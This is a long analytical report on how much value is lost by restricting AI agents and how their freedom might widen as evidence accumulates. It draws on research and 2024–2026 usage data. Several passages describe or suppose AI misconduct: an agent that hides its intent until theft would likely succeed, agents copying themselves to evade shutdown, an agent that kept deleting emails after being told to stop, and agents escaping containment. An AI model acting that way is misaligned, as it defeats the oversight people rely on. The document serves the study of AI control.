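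They begin with American output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development, and estimate that including public research roughly doubles the figure to 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research, so they think automating ordinary labour would be more valuable than automating research.

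They also think research will be hard to automate fully. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only 6, including just one of the five most important, required only abstract reasoning. The other eight included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

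*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI research could be automated early because AI researchers are expensive, their work faces little regulation, and AI companies understand it well. Research also depends on its best ideas, so a brilliant but unreliable system could still be useful. Governments might prioritize research on AI, computer chips and weapons because it would increase national power, even if automating ordinary jobs did more for growth. A commenter added that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than its economic value, and that Erdil and Barnett say little about people and AI working together.

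This dispute affects how much usefulness is lost by limiting AI systems, because research and ordinary work require different kinds of access. A research system might need a lot of computing power and weeks of uninterrupted work, but only at a few sites with experts present. Automating ordinary work means giving systems access to customer records, payments and machinery at millions of firms. A system that only gives advice can tell a bookkeeper how to reconcile the accounts, but the firm saves little until the system does the job itself.

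Even if Erdil and Barnett are right, narrowing doesn't necessarily lose more value. Many ordinary jobs consist of short tasks with modest stakes, which suit the limited services that Drexler proposed. Suppose that spending on labour is a fair guide to value, so that ordinary work counts for 20 and research for 1. If restrictions removed half the value of research but only a tenth of the value of ordinary work, the total loss would be 2.5 out of 21, or about 12%. If they removed a tenth of the value of research and half the value of ordinary work, the loss would be 10.1 out of 21, or about 48%. The percentages removed are invented, but they show that the loss depends mainly on how well ordinary jobs can be done under tight limits, which Erdil and Barnett's growth figures don't settle.

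### Costly restrictions and temporary ones

People often confuse two claims: that narrowing an AI's situation gives up a lot of value, and that the narrowing won't last. The first is true, even for a developer with no rivals, if much of AI's value comes from work that requires resources, access and uninterrupted time. The demand for automation matters more to the second claim. That claim also requires a premise missing from the original four: that the people who lose out from a restriction can lift it, and that no law, insurer or customer will stop them.

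A restriction can last even when it prevents large benefits. Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies that worked but had much less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears. Restrictions that give up very little can still collapse if competitors gain a small advantage by dropping them and everyone else follows. Carlsmith notes that pharmaceutical companies have strong reasons to be first to market, yet they haven't abandoned safety, perhaps because of regulation and legal liability. But he also points to climate change, which governments had failed to solve more than 30 years after scientists began to reach a consensus.

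These cases differ partly in who suffers the harm. A firm has a strong reason to keep an agent from emptying the firm's bank account. It has less reason to pay for a restriction that mainly protects everyone else, and even less if each deployment adds only slightly to the danger. We should therefore expect limits that protect an AI system's owner to last longer than limits that protect the public, unless governments enforce the latter.

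If AI can do most valuable work by giving advice, the argument fails at its third premise, because narrowing the AI's situation would sacrifice little usefulness and owners would gain little by ending the narrowing. *Tools want to become agents*, a short argument, suggests why advice might still lead to action. Suppose someone asks an AI system for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The system is itself one of those resources and may be the most effective one, so the best plan may be to let it act.

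An AI system could recommend a plan that gives it new permissions without any deception or desire for power, but only when the question is open enough to allow such an answer. A chemist who asks for a molecule won't get such a plan, but a director who asks how to double the firm's sales might. She could ask for a second plan that gives the system no new permissions and compare the two. If she trusts the system's predictions, the difference in predicted sales is what the restriction would cost her.

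## The view that freedom should widen as evidence accumulates

A firm can start an agent with few permissions, watch how it behaves, and grant more as its record grows and the staff get better at supervising it. This way, the firm doesn't have to decide in advance how much of AI's value comes from letting agents act. The director who wondered how much value she was losing to a restriction could find out by lifting it for one product line.

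This view treats freedom as a matter of degree. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, is an early statement of it. They wrote that no clear line separates agents from other AI systems, and that a system can be more or less of an agent depending on how complex its goals and surroundings are, how well it adapts to surprises, and how much it does without supervision. They suggested seven practices for keeping such systems safe, including checking that an agent suits the task, limiting its actions, requiring approval for some of them, and keeping the ability to interrupt it.

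"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" gives the example of a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have prevented this by making the model more reliable, the company running the agent by requiring approval for purchases, and the user by not letting a system known to make mistakes buy things. Ordinary unreliability is enough to justify starting with tight limits, even when the agent isn't seeking power.

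### Levels of freedom

Feng and colleagues (2025) divide autonomy into five levels according to the user's role. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds a separate scale, agency, for what an agent can perceive and affect. An agent can be at different levels on the two scales.

| Level | Autonomy: what the user does | Agency: what the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives each command | Only the material the user supplies |
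| 2 | Works back and forth with the agent | Safe local tools |
| 3 | Confirms the agent's plans | Outside sources, which it can read but not change |
| 4 | Approves consequential actions | Outside records, with changes that are cheap to undo |
| 5 | Monitors and can intervene | Outside records, with changes that are costly to undo |

Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy should usually have less reach, because people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. An agent that only reads new legislation and posts summaries could run all day with nobody directing it. An agent that sends formal legal notices should wait for a person's command. A firm that wants to give the second agent more autonomy could first let it write drafts that staff can amend.

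The scales help a firm see which changes would give an agent more freedom, but not when to make them. Safin and Balta sketch curves for the tradeoff between autonomy and reach, but say the curves aren't based on a formal relationship. Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose scoring an agent's impact and oversight from the code that runs it. This places the agent on a scale without running it, but the code can't show how well the agent has behaved.

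### Least autonomy

A firm with many agents could give each one only slightly more freedom and still create a dangerous combination. Computer security has long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its job requires. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that the principle is not enough for agents, because they can influence one another.

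Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, its divisions below, and individual files and systems at the bottom. The distance between actions *a* and *b* on two different resources is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* rises from 1 to 2 as the resources become more sensitive. Suppose *F* is 1.75. If only the whole company contains both resources, the distance is 1.75 × ½ = 0.875. If both belong to one division at depth 1, the distance is 1.75 × ⅛, or about 0.22.

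An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it could influence, directly or through others. One agent counts as influencing another if the two can communicate, or if it can write something the other reads, and if the distance their actions span reaches a threshold *θ*. The system satisfies least autonomy when three conditions hold:

1. No two actions in any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a limit *τ*.
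2. The firm has explicitly allowed every such influence between agents.
3. No agents can combine their powers in ways that defeat the firm's controls, for example when one agent influences another that approves its access.

In Parisel's worked example, *τ* is 0.5. One agent can alter audit evidence in one branch of the company and read legal records in another. These actions are 0.875 apart, which is more than *τ*, so the agent has too much authority even if it never deals with other agents. Elsewhere in the company, an agent requests the release of a resource and also writes the review evidence read by the agent deciding on the request. Someone checking these permissions one at a time could easily approve them all.

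A firm could run this check before each new grant. The check is deliberately cautious because it counts influence that might never occur. It also doesn't depend on conduct, so an agent with a clean record faces the same limits as a new one. The firm still has to choose *θ* and *τ*, which means deciding how much concentrated authority it will accept.

### Safety cases

A developer can write a safety case to justify giving a system wider freedom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The context matters because an argument that an agent is safe when an engineer reviews its changes doesn't show that the same agent is safe working alone. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers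 of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

OpenAI moved towards this approach in 2026, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. In August it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. In September it published guidelines that covered this type of training but not deployment, and called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power,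 because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a longer sequence. A model starts in a sealed research environment, then employees use it for practical work, and then the public gets access, with a safety review before each move. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies heavily on containment and monitoring. As the model gains access, its alignment matters more. The evidence about its aims therefore has to be strongest when containment is loosened, although most of it comes from the period of containment. The committees that may check these decisions belong to OpenAI or its foundation, so outsiders have to trust the company to judge its own decisions.

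### Approving actions or being able to intervene

People disagree most about when a user can stop approving actions and start monitoring. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that users can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve fewer actions individually than new users, but they interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that it is too early to mandate particular forms of involvement.

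One practical argument for widening an agent's freedom is that checking every action can take longer than the work itself. If an agent takes 400 actions an hour and a person needs 15 seconds to check each one, an hour of the agent's work takes 100 minutes to approve. The reviewer must either slow the agent down or start approving actions without reading them, which leaves a record of approvals for actions that nobody checked.

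Anthropic's evidence is weaker on whether monitoring catches dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, which shows that they were paying attention but not that they would notice a well-hidden theft. Some of the extra interruptions may come from experienced users attempting harder tasks. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if customers can use them freely, but it acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

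Intervention also has to come before the harm. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding a concern, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This could be fast enough to keep a week-long project from going wrong, but it is too slow to stop a payment that clears in seconds. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

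A narrower rule would require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic estimates that fewer than 1% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, so such a rule might interrupt little of the work agents do today. It would interrupt much more if agents started handling payments and official filings. The rule would also miss harm that builds up from many small reversible actions, though monitoring might catch it.

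### Limits based on ordinary reliability

Some people would base limits on reliability alone because they doubt that AI systems will seek power on a dangerous scale. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less important settings before people trusted it with consequential decisions. In their view, a system that took instructions so literally that the results were disastrous would fail long before anyone gave it much power.

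The length of record a firm needs depends on what it could lose. If an agent has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in any given week, the chance of *n* clean weeks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The break-even chances given earlier for a week with credentials were 10% and 2.5%. To rule these out with 95% confidence, a firm would need about 30 clean weeks for the first and 120 for the second. It would also have to grant the agent credentials to collect this record, unless it assumed that good conduct under tighter limits counted too.

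Somebody also has to check that the record is real. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent on an open network could gain an unearned reputation by registering several identities that vouch for each other. They suggest tying each identity to a verified person or organisation. A firm that keeps its own logs can check the record more easily than one that relies on ratings from strangers.

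Thorstad gives a philosophical reason to doubt the power-seeking argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI would disempower humanity, someone must show that agents would value power enough to accept this result to get it.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most objectives favour seeking power. Thorstad examines a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021) about an agent that can either enter a room, where it can move between several states, or shut down and stay in a single state forever. Turner and colleagues shuffle the values the agent gives to the possible states and find that at least as many arrangements favour entering the room as favour shutting down, because the room offers more options. They infer that agents will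 tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that agents will also gather resources at others' expense.

Thorstad has three objections:

- An agent that avoids shutdown need not want to disempower anyone. It might want to stay running so that it can save whales.
- Designers could replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same counting would then favour entering the network. Either the danger has an easy fix, or counting options doesn't predict what a sophisticated agent will do.
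- Shuffling an agent's values doesn't show which values training is likely to produce. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one.

These are good objections to the theorem as a forecast, but Thorstad's evidence about actual systems is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A chatbot's answer is little evidence of what an agent with tools would do. His conclusion also concerns catastrophe, so it leaves open whether an agent might take a password or some computing power that nobody meant it to have.

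If the doubters are right, narrowing an AI system's situation adds less safety for the same loss of usefulness. The firm that refused the week with credentials, which was worth 10 units against a worst loss of 400, did so because it put the chance of disaster at 5%. If 4 of those 5 percentage points came from fear of power-seeking and 1 from ordinary mistakes, removing the 4 points would make the permission worth 10 − 0.01 × 400 = 6 units, and the firm should grant it.

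### Whether a good record carries over

As Carlsmith warned, a capable system may notice that it has more influence than it had in testing, so its good conduct with few opportunities may be weak evidence of how it will behave with many. This is a particular problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A system that misunderstands instructions will probably do so in minor jobs too, but one that behaves well because theft would fail has no reason to steal in a minor job, so it will pass the test.

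This could happen with an agent that weighs its options like the employee who would steal only if her chance of success passed about 70%. If the agent's initial permissions give it a 5% chance of success and each new grant adds 10 percentage points, the firm will see perfect conduct at the first seven stages, up to 65%, and an attempted theft at the eighth.

One reply is to take small steps, as OpenAI did when it did smaller training runs before its largest. In the example, an attempt at the eighth stage would fail a quarter of the time, compared with one time in twenty for an agent whose chance of success had jumped straight from 5% to 95%. Small steps make it more likely that the first attempt fails and gives the firm a warning, and they limit what the agent can take. But an agent that expected more permissions could wait for better odds, and the firm would see its patience as further evidence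 of good character.

The firm could also make each grant reversible, with passwords that expire every week and spending limits it can lower at once. This works well against mistakes that people notice, but it can't bring back data that an agent has copied or money it has spent. Reid and colleagues discuss a more extreme risk, in which an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown, so that cancelling its permissions no longer stops it. A company that has dismissed its bookkeepers will also find it hard to take the accounts back from an agent, even if it has the legal right to do so immediately.

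Realistic tests might reveal how an agent would use greater influence before it is given that influence. For example, a developer could give it bank credentials that appear to work and see whether it uses them. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape containment, which tests the barriers but not whether a model would try to escape without instructions. Its training guidelines therefore also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting levels at which this awareness would block further progress, The Indian Express reports.

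Tests can catch an agent even if it recognises most of them. Suppose an agent would misuse the credentials whenever it thought they were real, and it recognised 90% of tests. If each test had an independent 10% chance of fooling it, its chance of passing 100 tests would be 0.9^100, or less than 1 in 30,000. This calculation fails if every test has the same flaw. A simulated company may have no real customers, and its payments may never reach another bank. An agent that noticed this could pass all 100 tests and another 1,000 with the same flaw.

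## How much freedom AI agents were given from 2024 to 2026, and what it yielded

Between 2024 and 2026, millions of people used AI agents, and companies and researchers collected data on what happened. These data can help test the claim that an AI system becomes more valuable as its users give it more freedom. The test has to separate what agents could do, what people let them do, and what people gained. Agents' abilities and freedom grew together over the period, so a gain from a better model can easily be mistaken for a gain from looser limits.

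### What agents could do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of agents' ability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as

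*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is its 50% horizon, and *k* is how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at 60 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours". METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

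Few firms would accept failure half the time, so a firm can't use a 50% horizon to decide how long a task it can safely hand over. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and *k* is 1, a value chosen for simplicity. It would then have an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, so the seven-minute figure only illustrates how quickly the length shrinks if the curve holds that far.

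The tasks are also better defined than most work, since each has a clear goal that a program can check. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR timed knew little about each task beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

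Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

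METR published a new assessment in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

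Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. Real projects are messier than test tasks, which people choose partly because a program can mark them. AI's ability has still grown, but the evidence for this is best where a program can check the result, which is also where people can most easily supervise an agent.

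### What people let agents do

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy has the most detailed figures on how much freedom people gave agents. It drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow a session from start to finish, and from agents built by its customers. For the customers' agents, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email) and could see each one only in isolation. To protect privacy, Claude rated the material, and Anthropic's staff didn't read it.

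One measure of freedom was the length of a turn, the time from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived. A small number of people were giving the agent much more freedom, while most used it for quick jobs.

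New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the difference in approval may come from users finding the setting that changes this.

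Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One reason it gives is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If autonomy depended only on ability, turn length should have jumped with each release.

It is tempting to measure the overhang by comparing turn lengths with time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, for several reasons:

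- A horizon is the time a person would need, and a turn is the time the agent took. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the two figures could describe the same piece of work.
- A faster model makes turns shorter even if its users give it exactly the same freedom.
- METR's agents work without human help, and nothing they do has real consequences. Claude Code's users interrupt it, and it stops to ask them questions.
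- A turn counts whether or not the work succeeds.

The gap between five hours and 42 minutes is therefore not evidence of an overhang by itself. The 45-second median isn't much better evidence, because a person who wants one line of code changed doesn't need an agent to work alone for an hour. Anthropic's argument from smooth growth is more persuasive, but it shows only that something besides new models affected the longest turns. More ambitious projects would have affected them too.

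Among the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was involved. People appeared to be less involved in harder work, taking part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This is consistent with people delegating more when the work is more ambitious, but it may only reflect how tedious it is to approve a long series of steps.

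The 0.8% figure may be too reassuring, because it is a share of actions and a task can contain many of them. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 8% of 10-action tasks and 55% of 100-action tasks would include at least one irreversible action. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, which would lower those percentages for most tasks and raise them for a few.

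Claude's risk ratings are even rougher. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude gave an average of 2.2 to agents trading cryptocurrency on their own for profit and 4.4 to agents retrieving medical records for a user. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It uses the scores to compare actions with one another, but some are hard to accept even as comparisons.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to around 10 actions overall, but about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and about 8 when users kept control of the details. The study leaves out sessions that ran without a user present. Anthropic says these are a substantial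 share of activity, and they probably include the agents with the most freedom.

### Tools that read and tools that act

An agent can work for an hour without approval and still be unable to change anything outside its own computer, because what it can affect depends on its tools. For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. He used a language model to sort the tools by what they let an agent do.

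| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reads or looks things up | Search for tickets | 51% |
| Analyses or plans | Work through a biomedical question | 13% |
| Acts on something outside the agent | Edit a file or send an email | 36% |

Most published tools can't change anything, but developers increasingly chose those that can, called action tools. Their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These are harder to limit, because a firm can easily forbid a tool that only transfers money, but an agent with a browser can reach a bank, a library and a shop through the same permission.

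Stein also looked at how much harm the actions might do, using a survey of American workers about the consequences of their decisions. Most action tools served occupations with medium stakes, such as administering computer systems. Finance was the exception. It had more action tools than expected given its stakes, and the number of packages that could make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in about a year. In other high-stakes occupations, tools usually handled the less serious parts of the job. Medical tools, for instance, could process an image but not authorise a prescription.

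Downloads are an imperfect guide to use. Stein found download figures for only about a fifth of the packages, and he had to assume that anyone who installed a package used every tool in it. He couldn't see whether an agent ever called the tool or whether its user had to approve each call. He suggests that the data may mostly reflect what developers were trying out. The data also exclude companies' private tools. Packages mainly for software and other computing work made up 90% of the downloads.

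Although developers gave agents tools with a wider reach, other evidence suggests that many companies still closely limited what the agents they relied on could do alone. Stein cites a survey of 306 people who build agents, in which 68% of those with agents in use typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person stepped in.

### What users gained

Anthropic's staff provide the most direct evidence that freedom and success increased together. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic counts this as further evidence of an overhang. But users have less to correct when a session goes well, so the higher success rate may have caused the drop in interventions. Anthropic also released a better model, Opus 4.5, during those months, and Claude judged which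 tasks had succeeded.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic again used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who directs the work but doesn't measure whether the work is better as a result. Leading the work is also quite different from writing the code, and Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's stock-market filing as summarised in Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026).

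METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and found that the company's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

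If METR is right, an AI company nearly doubled its pace while people kept directing most of the work. This is good evidence for the view that narrow deployment can keep much of AI's value, although an assistant inside an AI laboratory may have access to a great deal. The public has to take much of METR's finding on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check. In informal polls, employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest model as they would be without AI, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

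*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the broadest study of results outside the AI companies. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. It then compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

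| Tool | What the developer does | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Writes code with suggestions | +36% | +10% |
| Supervised agent | Watches the agent and approves its changes | +109% | +20% |
| Agent working alone | Assigns a task and reviews the result | +34% | None possible |

Together the tools raised commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, where new apps had become more common since mid-2025. People's use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not increased in any of the four.

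The comparison wasn't randomised, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Subscribing to a paid version of GitHub had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, which packages software to run on different computers, was associated with a 23% rise. Even if busy projects explained that entire rise, most of the gain from supervised agents would remain.

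They explain the drop between commits and releases with a model of production in stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before it with human effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* and the human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

where *θ* is how heavily the stage depends on the earlier output and *ρ* reflects how easily that output can replace human effort. Their results fit a *ρ* of −3, which means that it replaces human effort poorly. If we set *θ* at one half for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review and combine what the agents write.

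Effects on company earnings are even harder to see. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax did not rise. This measure is crude, since a firm whose gain grew from $1 million to $100 million would count the same in both years. Firms also often pay for new systems well before they benefit from them. Still, if looser limits on agents were quickly making large firms more profitable, we might expect at least some of the firms that had recently begun scaling up to report an effect.

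### Whether value followed freedom

Demirer and colleagues found that supervised agents added about three times as much as autocomplete, while agents working alone added roughly as much as autocomplete, so the gains didn't rise steadily with independence. The comparison slightly disadvantages agents working alone, because developers who used them often also had supervised agents and could give those the most suitable work. Still, the results suggest that much of the benefit came from letting an agent act at all, with a person still watching.

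Better models explain part of the gains. Demirer and colleagues tracked developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The increase in their commits stabilized while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 arrived. Autocomplete, whose underlying model changed little during the study period, showed no such rise. The longest Claude Code turns grew smoothly through the arrival of Opus 4.5. If longer turns had been producing the gains, we would expect turn length and commits to rise at about the same time. This comparison is only suggestive, because the commit figures cover early adopters and the turn figures cover only the longest turn in every thousand.

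Anthropic found that people who knew their subject well got about 12 actions from each prompt, while novices got about 5. Claude could verify success in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. This is probably because experts give clearer instructions and notice errors sooner, which lets the agent do more and makes it more likely to succeed. The figures are therefore weak evidence that giving an agent more freedom improves its work, and a novice who copied an expert's settings might only get more mistakes.

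The value of the work rose while people still did most of the planning. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would have cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose 27% from October 2025 to April 2026. Users spent less time fixing broken code and more on running software, analysing data and writing documents. These estimates are coarse, but they suggest that an agent can become much more useful without first being given the power to decide what to do.

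The evidence is weakest on the permissions that people argue over most. Software, which is unusually easy to supervise, accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Hardly any of these figures come from hospitals or banks, which might gain or lose more by giving agents freedom.

Even within software, the agents that worked alone could not publish a release, so nobody knows how much that permission would have added. Demirer and colleagues' model implies that a tool helps more when it enters closer to the finished product, because fewer stages of human work remain before the product reaches the customer. Letting agents publish might therefore add far more than letting them write more code, but it would also remove one of the last points at which a person could catch a bad change. To measure the benefit, a firm could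 give the same AI model to similar teams, let only some of the agents publish, and compare what customers used and what the firm had to repair.

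## Splitting long tasks into short supervised episodes

A firm that doesn't want an agent to work alone for a week can divide the week's work into short episodes, have the agent do one at a time, and check each result before the next begins. The firm still gets a week's work, but the agent never runs unsupervised for more than, say, an hour. However, people have to spend time dividing the work and checking it.

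### Running one piece at a time

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new database, a job that would take a skilled engineer 16 hours. An engineer could supervise an agent like this:

1. She divides the job into pieces that each produce something she can check, such as a list of the old database's fields or a script that copies one table.
2. She starts the agent on one piece and gives it only the files and permissions that piece requires.
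3. The agent finishes or runs out of time. Its session closes and its temporary passwords expire.
4. She checks the result. If it is wrong, she discards it and runs the piece again.
5. She opens a new session for the next piece and passes on only what that piece needs, leaving out the agent's other notes.

The software that runs the agent has to enforce the stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

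Starting afresh also helps accuracy, because a language model's earlier mistakes stay in the text it works from and can mislead it. *LEAD* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a model solving a puzzle sees only the current position and produces one move. But a model with no record of earlier steps may not be able to tell that one of them was wrong, so the checker has to catch mistakes as they happen.

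The idea is older than today's agents. In the late 2010s Ought, a research non-profit, studied whether people could solve hard problems by dividing them into small questions and giving each to someone who knew little about the rest. It called this approach factored cognition. If it worked, AI systems might one day answer the small questions without any one of them managing the whole problem. Drexler's bounded services rest on a similar hope.

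### Short episodes and short-term aims

An episode limits how long a system works but not how far ahead it plans. An agent whose goal was to be running on as many computers as possible five years from now could leave notes for later episodes, or write code in one episode that gave it extra access in a later one.

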